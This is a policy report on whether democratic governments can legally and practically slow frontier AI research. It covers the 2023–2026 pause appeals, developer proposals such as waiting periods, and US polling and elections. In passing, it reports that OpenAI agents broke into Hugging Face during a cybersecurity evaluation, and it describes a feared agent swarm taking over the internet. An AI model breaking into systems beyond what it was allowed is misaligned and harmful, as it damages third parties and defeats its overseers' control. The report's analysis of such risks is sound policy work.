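# Whether democratic governments can slow frontier AI research, and how their legal authority compares with the power of AI developers

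## What slowing frontier AI research means, and how authority differs from power

Frontier AI research is building artificial intelligence systems more capable than any that exist. A few companies do most of it, and most of the leading ones are in the United States. Citizens, researchers, legislators and even some heads of those companies have asked for the work to slow down or stop, but no democratic government has ordered it to. A government may lack the legal authority to order a slowdown or halt, or it may have the authority and still be unable or unwilling to make it happen. These problems have different remedies, but public argument often confuses them.

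### From research to release

An AI model is a very large file of numbers called weights. The weights set the strength of the connections in a network of simple processing units, and training means adjusting them until the network performs well. A frontier model is at or near the highest capability anyone has reached, and a frontier developer is a company that trains such models.

Capability is hard to define in a statute, so the scope of California's frontier AI law, SB 53, depends on computation instead. The law applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second, roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100, would need about 3,000 years to perform that many operations, while a hundred thousand such chips running at 40 per cent of their rated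 speed would need about a month. A legal cutoff of this kind is called a compute threshold.

Few organisations can assemble that much hardware. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Universities now produce few notable models, and industry accounted for over 90 per cent of those of 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026). Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and the Chinese company Alibaba all released new flagship models within ten days in November 2026, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026).

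Developers build a model in overlapping stages. They start with research, testing ideas about data, design and training methods in many small experiments. In pre-training, the model then learns general patterns from an immense body of text, images and other material. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Post-training refines the model using worked examples, human ratings or answers that a computer can check. Pre-training and post-training together make up the training run, which is the computation that produces a model and excludes its later use. The developer then connects the model to tools, filters and an interface, and deploys it.

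Deployment means making a trained model available for use, either externally, to customers or the public, or internally, to the company's own staff. Internal deployment usually comes first. According to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026), developers increasingly use their own most capable models to automate AI research, with little outside oversight. These internal versions often have fewer safeguards than the public ones, and they may have permissions that no customer gets, such as the ability to start a training run. A model that the public has never seen therefore helps to make the next one. The extreme form of this is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems.

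A government order takes effect at one of these stages and can leave the others alone.

| Target of the order | What stops | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Particular experiments or methods | Training by known methods; use of existing models |
| Training run | Production of a new model | Small experiments; use of every existing model |
| Internal use | Work that staff and AI agents do with the model | Research and training by other means; sales to customers |
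| Public release | Customers' access | Research, training and internal use |

Lawmakers have tended to regulate the release of models because release is visible to them. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) gives the example of the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in September 2025. The bill defines deployment as giving access to a model outside the developer's custody, and it prohibits deployment by developers who do not comply. A company could therefore use a model internally for years without triggering that prohibition, however capable the model was. The June 2026 US order that took two Anthropic models offline also applied to models already in use.

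Developers can also release a model to some users and not others. Anthropic sells Claude Fable 5.2 to the general public but offers Claude Mythos 5.2 only to organisations it has vetted. TecAdmin describes the two as the same underlying model, with fewer cybersecurity and biology safeguards on Mythos. An order against Mythos alone would leave that underlying model on sale as Fable.

Orders against training do nothing about models that already exist, but training is much easier to detect than a finished model. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, an analysis from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (which favours restraint), estimates that a model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Officials can therefore look for a warehouse full of machinery during training, but once it ends they have to look for a file.

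### Slowdowns, pauses, bans and licences

A slowdown is any deliberate reduction in the pace of frontier research. A pause is a temporary halt and a ban is a permanent one, and either can cover the whole field or a single practice within it. Proposals from November 2026 differ in scope. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) mentions a limit on the share of computing power used for research and development, which would slow the work without halting it. It also reports that a growing number of members of Congress want to ban recursive self-improvement, which would leave other kinds of frontier research lawful.

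The same month, California's government published recommendations that would let state officials shut down an AI model in an emergency. The state would have to lift the order once the imminent danger had passed, so the order would only pause one model. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that the recommendations are not binding and that California has no authority today to order such a shutdown.

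A licensing rule bars developers from training or releasing a model until the government gives permission, even if it is slow to respond, whereas without such a rule they may go ahead until somebody with the right to object does so. Licensing need not slow anything down if officials grant permission quickly, and it can be combined with a ban. *Silicon Sovereigns* (Chesterman, 2026) recounts how British law on embryo research combined the two by providing for licences and prohibiting experiments on embryos more than fourteen days after fertilisation.

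All of these are government actions. An appeal is a public request to slow down. It can be a letter, speech, petition, poll or citizens' assembly verdict, and it binds nobody.

### Authority and power

Legal authority is the right, under a constitution or statute, to give a binding order. For example, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has the authority to refuse to approve a new drug, and a company that sells the drug anyway breaks the law. Power is the ability to get a result, with or without a legal right to do so.

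How far a government's power falls short of its authority depends largely on state capacity and political will. State capacity is the staff, money, information and skill that make an order effective. For example, the FDA can judge a drug because companies must send it their trial plans and results, and because it employs people who can understand them. Political will is the readiness of officials to use their authority and take the blame for the consequences. US aviation regulators had the authority to ground the Boeing 737 MAX on the day of its second fatal crash, in March 2019, but they used it three days later, after China and the European Union had already acted.

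AI policy also has an example of a change in political will. In January 2025, the Biden administration adopted export controls on the weights of certain advanced models. The next administration declined to enforce the rule and moved to rescind it (Chesterman, 2026, *Architecture Without an Architect?*). The government still had its powers over exports, and it kept and adapted the controls on advanced chips.

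Companies cannot issue binding orders to a government, but they can influence it. Instrumental power is influence that a company gains by acting in politics, as when a drug maker pays lobbyists to press for shorter clinical trials. Structural power is influence that a company has because a government depends on its investment, products or knowledge. If one factory makes a country's whole supply of a heart medicine, an inspector who finds contamination there will hesitate to close it, even if the company does no lobbying.

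Chesterman argues that for frontier AI, state authority no longer "maps neatly onto the sources of power that matter most". Private firms decide what to build, how quickly, with what safeguards and when to release it. States can still regulate markets, restrict the supply of chips and impose costs, so he does not conclude that they are weak. A lever is any specific means by which a government can change what a developer does. Some levers are legal orders, while others, such as a government's decision to buy its software from another supplier, require no power to command the developer.

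### Five conditions for an appeal to work

Verity Harding, a former head of public policy at Google DeepMind, has written that the world has "neither the political will nor capacity" to steer AI for general benefit, a remark that Chesterman's *Silicon Sovereigns* quotes. Will and capacity can fail separately, and a government that has both may still lack a law to act under. Before an appeal slows research through government action, five things must all hold:

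1. Officials decide to act.
2. The law lets them. In a federation this includes the question of preemption, a federal rule that overrides state law on the same subject.
3. They can see what developers are doing.
4. They can enforce the order.
5. The work does not simply move elsewhere, to another country or another company.

The list is this report's own way of organizing the question, not a theory from the literature. It leaves out one route, in which a developer responds to the appeal by slowing down voluntarily. The drawback is that the developer can speed up again whenever it chooses. An appeal to government mainly affects the decision to act, since a million signatures may change a minister's mind but do not give an inspector the right to enter a building.

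To see how the conditions work, suppose a government reads in a newspaper in early March that a company on its territory has begun an unusually large training run. The company is using 100,000 chips in a rented data centre and expects to finish at the end of May. At the speeds given earlier, the run would use about three times as much computation as California's threshold. The government wants to stop the run in April.

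The cabinet has to agree first. The tax office runs on the company's software and the country's pension funds own its shares, and the finance minister raises both concerns before the company has begun lobbying. If the cabinet decides to go ahead anyway, its lawyers report that the national AI law requires the company to publish a safety plan and report accidents, but has no provision for stopping a training run before an accident happens. An old emergency-powers act might be read to allow it, but a judge could suspend an order based on such a loose reading. Parliament could pass a new law, but probably not by April.

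Officials must then establish what the company is doing. The same chips can be used to train a model or to answer customers' questions, and a court will want stronger evidence than a newspaper report. Officials therefore need the company's records or monitoring equipment in the data centre, and people who can interpret them. Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem. A regulator may be unable to demand information until it has shown that a company falls under the law, but it needs that information, such as how much computation the company has used, to show this. New York's RAISE Act partly addresses the problem by requiring large developers to register, although the register does not reveal what systems they run internally.

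Suppose the government gets its evidence and serves the order on the company and on the owner of the data centre, who can cut the power. The company replies that pre-training finished last week and that it is now only fine-tuning, which the order does not mention. The government needs someone who can tell within days whether that is true. Developers also save copies of a model during training. Unless the order covers those copies, a halt partway through training leaves the company with a weaker model it can still refine and use.

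The last difficulty is that the company may carry on abroad. Unlike a data centre, a model is easy to move. Barnett estimates that the weights of the top openly available models take up around one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. With enough rented chips in another country, the company could resume training from its most recent saved copy. Even if the company obeys in full, a rival may finish a similar run in June, in which case the government will have stopped the run it was worried about but hardly slowed the frontier.

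All five conditions must hold, so moderate doubts about each add up to a large doubt about whether they all will. If each had an 80 per cent chance of being met, independently of the others, all five would hold about one time in three. In practice the conditions affect one another. Officials who cannot see a training run have little reason to decide anything about it, and a cabinet that expects the work to move abroad may never ask its lawyers whether it has the authority to act.

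## Who has called for a slowdown and what followed

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of powerful technologies, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, the first widely signed appeal to slow frontier research. The open letter appeared about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. More than 30,000 people signed it, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the entrepreneur Elon Musk. They asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, in a way outsiders could verify. If the laboratories did not agree quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

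No laboratory paused. Musk launched his own AI company, xAI, that July, and within a year Google and Anthropic had each announced a model that they said outperformed GPT-4. Governments imposed no moratorium but became much more interested in the subject. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report training runs of more than 10^26 operations, and a few days later the UK hosted the first international summit on AI safety. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and California later wrote the same figure into SB 53. It is hard to say how much of this interest was due to the letter, because ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, had come out four months before it and had already alarmed many politicians.

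The signatories wanted the laboratories to spend the six months agreeing on safety protocols. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks the laboratories would have learned little. Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the models of 2023 could hardly act on their own or deceive anyone, so studying their dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. His objection is to the letter's timing, and it leaves open whether a pause would be useful now that models misbehave in ways worth studying.

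In October 2025 the institute published a shorter statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks, until scientists broadly agreed that the work could be safe and the public strongly supported it. The signatories ranged from Bengio and his fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton to Steve Bannon and Prince Harry. The statement had no addressee and no end date. It is also harder to turn into an order than the 2023 request, because an inspector can count the operations in a training run, but nobody can reliably predict which run will produce superintelligence. More than a year later, no developer has renounced the goal of building superintelligence, and no democratic government has prohibited its development.

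### Appeals from inside the companies

In 2026 AI developers began to make their own appeals. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which focused mainly on US policy, Amodei called for binding regulation modeled on aviation safety. Qualified outsiders would test every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could make the other dangers worse. If a model failed, the government could block or reverse its release. This power applied to deployment, so a developer could continue training. Amodei thought stricter measures might become necessary "perhaps relatively soon" but advised against getting ahead of the evidence. Anthropic published a legislative proposal alongside the essay and promised to spend substantial money promoting it.

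The following month, employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, that asked for preparation for a possible slowdown but not for a slowdown itself. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz describes the argument that followed over when a slowdown would be prudent and whether it made sense to prepare for one. Many people then became far more alarmed when it emerged that a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation.

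Amodei was one of them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, he took up the employees' phrase and wrote that developers must slow the rate at which they improve their models. He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was the Hugging Face attack. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same faults could use a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, to take over the entire internet. He hoped slowing down would gain a year or two for safety research, and stressed that this did not mean halting training.

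His plan had three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives independent evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, but the second requires help from the US government because rivals who agree to limit their progress may break competition law. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reports that Amodei wanted an antitrust waiver for this. He also suggested an international speed limit on AI that improves itself, which he compared with the SALT treaties on nuclear missiles and considered to be at the very edge of what is possible. Infobae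 criticizes Anthropic for promising on its own only to let others watch it, while any actual slowing depended on somebody else.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied the same day that he agreed and that OpenAI would admit evaluators on the same terms, and Musk wrote that Amodei was right (Financial Express, *‘We must slow the pace’*, 2026). OpenAI's chief scientist had said a few days earlier that he hoped for a slowdown (Kahn, *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, 2026).

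On 23 September Altman and Amodei briefed the UN Security Council. Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) reports that Altman told the Council, as he had been telling others that month, that people must stay in control of AI. The Council can give states binding orders, but a briefing involves no vote, and the United States and China can each veto a resolution. The two countries did agree that month, in direct talks, to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

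### The proposals of 30 November 2026

Amodei published a sequel on 30 November, and OpenAI published its own proposal within hours. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that the technology has great benefits and that developers can make it safe. But he now wanted a law, and he set out five principles for it:

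1. Developers assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using it internally, and they publish serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders test frontier models, and the government can block training, internal use or release if the risk to the public is unacceptable.
3. Every frontier developer admits embedded evaluators.
4. Developers wait, at first for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. An agency can lengthen the wait.
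5. The authorities can stop the training or deployment of a model that reaches a set level of capability without matching safety and security.

In June, Dario Amodei asked for government control over releases. Five months later, he asked for control over training and internal use as well, which most existing rules do not cover. According to passages quoted in thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he also wanted states to remain free to pass stricter laws and companies to remain liable for harm even when they had complied with the regulations.

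The fourth principle is the speed limit, a waiting period before a new model may contribute to research, which gives people time to examine it first. A simple ban on recursive self-improvement would be hard to write because developers have used models for years for routine jobs such as writing code that filters training data. A waiting period spares lawmakers some of the trouble of separating such jobs from research that a model does on its own. Somebody must still decide which models are "significantly" more capable and which research counts as improving capabilities.

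Amodei announced that Anthropic had begun to act on these principles voluntarily. It had moved the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it behaves as its developers intend) and better protect its weights from theft. Amodei said that no specific security incident had caused the delay (Landymore, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, 2026). Smaller-scale research continued, and Anthropic would wait longer if its safeguards were not good enough in January (Mynavi News, *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱*, 2026). The company had also transferred dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, and was transferring more than 100 others.

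Anthropic also adopted a short version of the waiting period as an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research meant to make future models more capable. It may still use the model for safety and security research once it judges internal use safe.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that favours a full pause, estimated the effect of these measures with its own model of AI progress. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives a median estimate that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continues during the delay. He thinks this estimate is slightly too low. If Anthropic kept the 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress, it would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation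 of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A legal wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. The estimates for the legal wait assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which Lifland calls generous. All of these figures come from wide distributions, so they are more useful for comparing the measures than for predicting dates.

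The mathematician Olle Häggström complained in September that Amodei's proposal was like slowing a car near the edge of a canyon, in thick fog, when the driver needed to stop. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) now thinks he overestimated even the slowdown. He supposes that Anthropic might build six more generations of Claude once recursive self-improvement takes off. A 14-day wait for each generation would delay development by twelve weeks in total.

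*People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI's proposal signed by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, contained two principles. The first was to limit how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, with limits that could loosen as safety techniques and human abilities improve. The second was to require developers to show that they have sufficient safeguards before they pass each capability threshold. The test at the first threshold would be whether people can still monitor what the models are doing.

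OpenAI suggested using perplexity, along with other evaluations, to locate the thresholds. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model that typically gives the correct next word a one-in-ten chance has a perplexity of about 10. Perplexity is an awkward basis for a common rule. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has admitted that it is hard to compare between companies and misses the gains from step-by-step reasoning, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. OpenAI promised to publish its own figures over time, but it calculates them with internal code, so outsiders cannot check them.

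The larger difference between OpenAI's proposal and Amodei's plan is who decides. OpenAI's proposal relies on standards that developers would share, and it names no regulator, initial limit or penalty. Altman called it a "high-level idea" in a post quoted by NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

### Sanders in the Senate

Two days later, on 2 December, Senator Bernie Sanders told the Senate that AI was a "national emergency". The phrase had no legal effect because only the president can declare a national emergency, as Gioino (2026) pointed out in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*. Sanders wanted much more than Amodei did. He has introduced a bill to ban superintelligence and pause work on other advanced systems until new safety rules are in place, and he plans to reintroduce it in January, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares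 AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026). Common Dreams also reports that Anthropic was halting development of its most advanced models, but Anthropic postponed only one pre-training run.

Sanders cited the executives' warnings about AI, although he did not trust the executives. He quoted Amodei on how difficult AI systems are to control and Musk on his doubt that humans will still control AI in ten years, according to Hindustan Times' *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national emergency'*. He told senators that anyone who dismissed such fears was asking the public to rely on the decency and honesty of the billionaires who own the companies.

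### Whether the appeals serve the companies

When a company warns that its product could endanger civilisation, it also advertises how capable the product is. Amodei's November essay included some direct advertising. He wrote that Claude had helped Anthropic replace outside software with its own, and shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell that day, according to Mynavi News. A joint slowdown could also suit the companies already in front. Amodei wrote in September that coordination would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

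*Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the software developer's blog Tech Trenches, makes a more detailed case. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, eleven days before the essay. Nobody outside the company had seen the original date for the training run, or will see the run begin. In its October share prospectus, the company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month as a risk to investors. Once the shares were trading, it presented the same delay as leadership on safety, while still releasing new products on schedule. The shares rose about 7 per cent on the day of the essay, although the blogger concedes that index funds had to buy them that day anyway.

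The prospectus also supports Anthropic's defence. Because false statements in a prospectus carry legal risk, the blogger accepts that the company did postpone something. Anthropic also warned investors in the prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and cost it revenue. Amodei's legislative requests are even harder to explain as self-protection. A company trying to protect itself would ask Congress to override state laws and limit its liability, but he opposed both and asked for the government to have the power to stop Anthropic's own training runs. thezvi, who considers Anthropic's safety standards woefully inadequate, thinks the company sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts its own interests, and sometimes does not.

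The most obvious objection is that Altman and Amodei could simply slow down. OpenAI replies that it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, at a real competitive disadvantage and without knowing whether other developers were working to comparable standards. A developer that slows down alone falls behind its competitors and may barely affect the frontier. A sincere executive would therefore have reason to ask for common rules, but an insincere one could make the same argument. Until outsiders can check when companies paused and what they lost by it, there is good reason to discount the companies' claims about their own sacrifices. The case for common rules does not depend on the executives' motives. Bengio and others who do not run AI companies asked for stricter measures years earlier, and Lifland and Häggström object that Amodei wants too little.

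### What the appeals changed

| Appeal | Who asked whom | Request | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | Future of Life Institute and signatories, to AI laboratories and then governments | Six months without training beyond GPT-4 | No laboratory paused |
| Statement, October 2025 | The institute and signatories, to nobody in particular | Ban on superintelligence until it is safe and has public support | No ban |
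| Essay, June 2026 | Amodei, mainly to US policymakers | Mandatory testing and a power to block releases | No federal law |
| Open letter, July 2026 | Employees of AI companies | Preparation for a possible slowdown | Amodei took up the idea in September |
| Essay, 12 September 2026 | Amodei, to developers and governments | Evaluators, joint limits and global agreements | Some access for evaluators; no joint limits |
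| UN briefing, 23 September 2026 | Altman and Amodei, to the Security Council | Continued human control of AI | No binding limit on research |
| Essay, 30 November 2026 | Amodei, to US lawmakers | Five principles, including a waiting period | Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait |
| Essay, 30 November 2026 | OpenAI, to other developers | Limits tied to capability and safeguards | No agreed limit |
| Speech, 2 December 2026 | Sanders, to Congress | Pause on advanced AI and ban on superintelligence | Bill due again in January |

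These appeals helped put a slowdown on the political agenda, although critics often say they failed. In 2023 the leading developers carried on despite them, but by September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had all publicly backed a slower pace. The appeals were not the only cause. Amodei says faster progress and the Hugging Face attack changed his mind. But the letters had already made the idea of a slowdown familiar by the time events made it seem urgent.

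Calls for a slowdown have had a real but small effect on company conduct. Altman's promise to admit evaluators is the clearest example, because he made it in reply to Amodei's essay. Anthropic has since begun working with such evaluators, and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that the US government and six technology companies signed in late September, recommends similar steps across the industry. But thezvi reports that evaluators have not received the full access an employee has, partly because the companies have trade secrets to protect. Anthropic's training delay is weaker evidence that appeals work, because Amodei runs the company. OpenAI's pauses between July and September followed incidents with its own agents.

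The critics are right so far about binding law. Biden's order came closest to a federal response, but it only required developers to report large training runs and did not limit them. The California and New York laws that Anthropic supported are also about disclosure. It is too early to count the autumn's appeals as legislative failures, because even a popular statute usually takes more than three months to pass. The same can't be said of the 2023 letter, which is more than three and a half years old. According to Gioino, Sanders will have a Senate majority behind him in January, but his bill would also have to pass the House and either be signed by the president or be passed over his veto.

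## Why public support for a slowdown has not become law

Most Americans tell pollsters that they want AI to slow down, yet Congress has passed no law that would slow it. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, cites a *Wall Street Journal* poll in which 57 per cent of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation and 63 per cent favoured a pause in AI development and data-centre construction to give time for safeguards. Austin gives neither the sample nor the exact questions. The second figure also covers both AI development and data-centre construction, so someone who only wanted to keep a data centre out of the neighbourhood could have said yes.

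For a majority like this to produce a law, four things must be true:

1. The preference is firm, so people keep it when they hear what a slowdown would cost.
2. It decides how they vote.
3. Legislators respond to it.
4. The procedure lets legislators act.

There is good evidence that Americans want slower and safer AI, but much weaker evidence that they want a halt. The biggest obstacle in Congress is procedural, because a bill needs votes from the party whose supporters care least about slowing AI down.

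### How firm the preference is

Public concern about the speed of AI development began before the incidents of 2026. In 2023 YouGov surveyed 1,001 voters for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank. Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* reported that 72 per cent wanted to slow development down and 8 per cent wanted to speed it up. In a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, published in October 2026, 64 per cent of adults said AI was developing too fast, 27 per cent said the pace was about right and 8 per cent said it was too slow, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). The questions differed, so the lower figure does not mean that concern has fallen.

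Very few adults wanted to stop AI completely, and most thought the United States had to develop it faster than China, according to a YouGov poll for CBS News (*Will AI harm humans?*, 2026). YouGov interviewed 2,051 adults on 16–18 September 2026, days after Amodei's first essay on pacing. The United States could slow down and stay ahead only if China also slowed down or the American lead were large enough to give some of it up. *Proceed with Caution*, a memo from the centre-left think tank Third Way, describes voters who would give up some speed for safety but would not freeze innovation.

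Poll answers also depend on the alternative the question offers. In a May 2026 Fox News poll of 1,002 registered voters, 80 per cent said AI rules should put protecting the public first, and 19 per cent said promoting innovation (*Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*, 2026). The question did not ask respondents to accept any drawback. Austin cites another poll in which 86 per cent supported independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", which mentions a drawback, but only vaguely. A September Politico poll named a more specific one. In it, 63 per cent of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but they split over whether to slow down if that might mean falling behind other countries (Goddard, *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, 2026).

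The widest gap between polls came in 2024, over SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of large AI models. Nearly four in five voters supported it in a poll for a group that backed the bill, but fewer than three in ten did in a poll for the California Chamber of Commerce, a general business group.

Opinion also differs by party, which national averages don't show. In the AP-NORC poll, about three-quarters of Democrats but only half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026) reports a CNBC poll that asked supporters of Trump's MAGA movement to choose between a pause and letting companies continue while Congress works on regulations. Nearly 55 per cent chose to let companies continue, and 27 per cent chose a pause. A Republican senator who fears a primary challenge will pay more attention to those voters than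 to the national average.

Opposition to data centres is broader and grew quickly in 2026. The share of Americans who opposed new ones in their area rose from 49 per cent in a survey ending in March to 61 per cent in one run from 16 June to 19 July, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply* (2026). Views of AI in general and demand for regulation barely changed in those months, so fear of AI probably did not drive the increase.

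When a *New York Times* and Siena poll in early September asked 1,503 likely voters about their main worries over data centres, 32 per cent named water use or the environment, 21 per cent named the effect on local communities and resources, and 18 per cent expressed a general distrust or dislike of AI. TechRadar's *Surprise surprise, AI data centers are still incredibly unpopular across the US* (2026) reports that 56 per cent favoured limits and 38 per cent a total ban on construction. Companies can meet some of these objections without slowing research. *Americans open to data centers with guardrails, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that support for statewide moratoriums weakens when companies promise to pay the related electricity costs and reduce the local environmental damage.

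### Whether AI decides votes

In the *New York Times* poll, most voters gave the economy and foreign policy a higher priority than data centres. Two months later, 56 per cent of voters in an exit poll called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The two results are compatible because a voter can call several issues major factors but rank only one first. Also, a Democrat who dislikes data centres would usually have voted Democratic anyway.

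Voters also find it hard to vote for a slowdown when the parties have not taken clear sides. Few Americans in the AP-NORC poll thought either party was better at handling AI. In a January 2026 survey of 1,005 registered voters, 63 per cent lacked confidence that the federal government could regulate AI properly, according to Fox News' *Too Fast, Too Unchecked?* (2026). A legislator who promises a pause may therefore get less credit for it than public support for one would suggest.

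The midterm elections of 3 November gave Democrats majorities of at least 259–173 in the House and 56–44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow 2026) credits anger over data centres with helping Democrats in key races. Sherrod Brown beat a Republican senator in Ohio and Gina Hinojosa beat a Republican governor in Texas, after both campaigned on unease about data centres. But *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler 2026) also describes national conditions that strongly disfavoured Republicans, who lost in places where they had seemed safe. In those conditions, many Democrats who attacked the AI industry would have won without mentioning it. Separating the two effects would require comparing these candidates with Democrats in similar districts who campaigned on other things.

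Local ballots are clearer evidence of public opinion because people voted directly on the issue. Forty-three cities voted to restrict data-centre development, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026). But those votes were about land, water and electricity, and a developer can build elsewhere.

William Lawrence, who won a House seat in Michigan, called for a pause on AI development, and Abdul El-Sayed, the state's senator-elect, wants to ban superintelligence and recursive self-improvement. Their victories show that a candidate can take such a position and win, but they are not a national mandate for a pause. A pause was not on the ballot, and most Democratic candidates did not make it central to their campaigns.

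### Election money and lobbying

Two rival networks of super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates, fought over AI policy. Leading the Future, backed by the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wants light federal regulation. It spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates won. Public First, partly funded by Anthropic, wants stricter rules. By its own count it spent more than $63 million, and 10 of its 17 candidates won, according to NDTV Profit. Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats, so its better record does not show that it had more influence.

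Their biggest direct fight was a Democratic primary in Manhattan in June. Leading the Future spent $8 million against Alex Bores, the architect of New York's AI safety law, and Public First spent $15 million for him, but he lost. But the victory also mobilised safety advocates, and OpenAI employees protested so strongly that Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million.

By autumn the industry's money had become a political liability. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, describes AI super PACs changing tactics in response to a bipartisan backlash, and Miller and colleagues report that both networks largely stopped supporting candidates directly in general elections. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, found that the side supported by crypto and AI super PACs had lost nine of the twelve competitive races with a result by the morning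 after the vote. This count is a poor measure of what AI money can do because it also covers crypto, whose main super PAC alone spent $166 million.

Candidates also did not always adopt the views of the donors who helped them. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, Florida's governor-elect, who then supported state AI rules that the group's funders oppose.

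Lobbying between elections attracts less attention, and its record is mixed. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI bill in May 2026, but the governor signed it. According to Lau and colleagues, the Trump administration agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to approved Chinese customers after months of lobbying by its chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had built a close relationship with the president.

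Anthropic has also lobbied, giving members of Congress a private draft bill that would let the Commerce Department ask a federal judge to halt a model. The danger would have to be imminent and threaten either more than $1 billion in damage or death or serious injury to more than 50 people, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The bill would strip all other federal agencies of any power to suspend a model and override some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. It is much narrower than what Amodei publicly asked for at the end of November, when he wanted the government to control training and states to keep stricter laws. Either Anthropic's position changed within weeks or its draft reflected what it thought Congress would accept.

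### Whether legislators respond to majorities

*Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, is the best-known test of how far American policy follows public opinion. They took 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 that asked whether people favoured a particular change in federal policy, and checked whether the change happened within four years. For each question, they estimated support among middle-income people and among the affluent, at the 90th percentile of income, and recorded which major interest groups were for and against.

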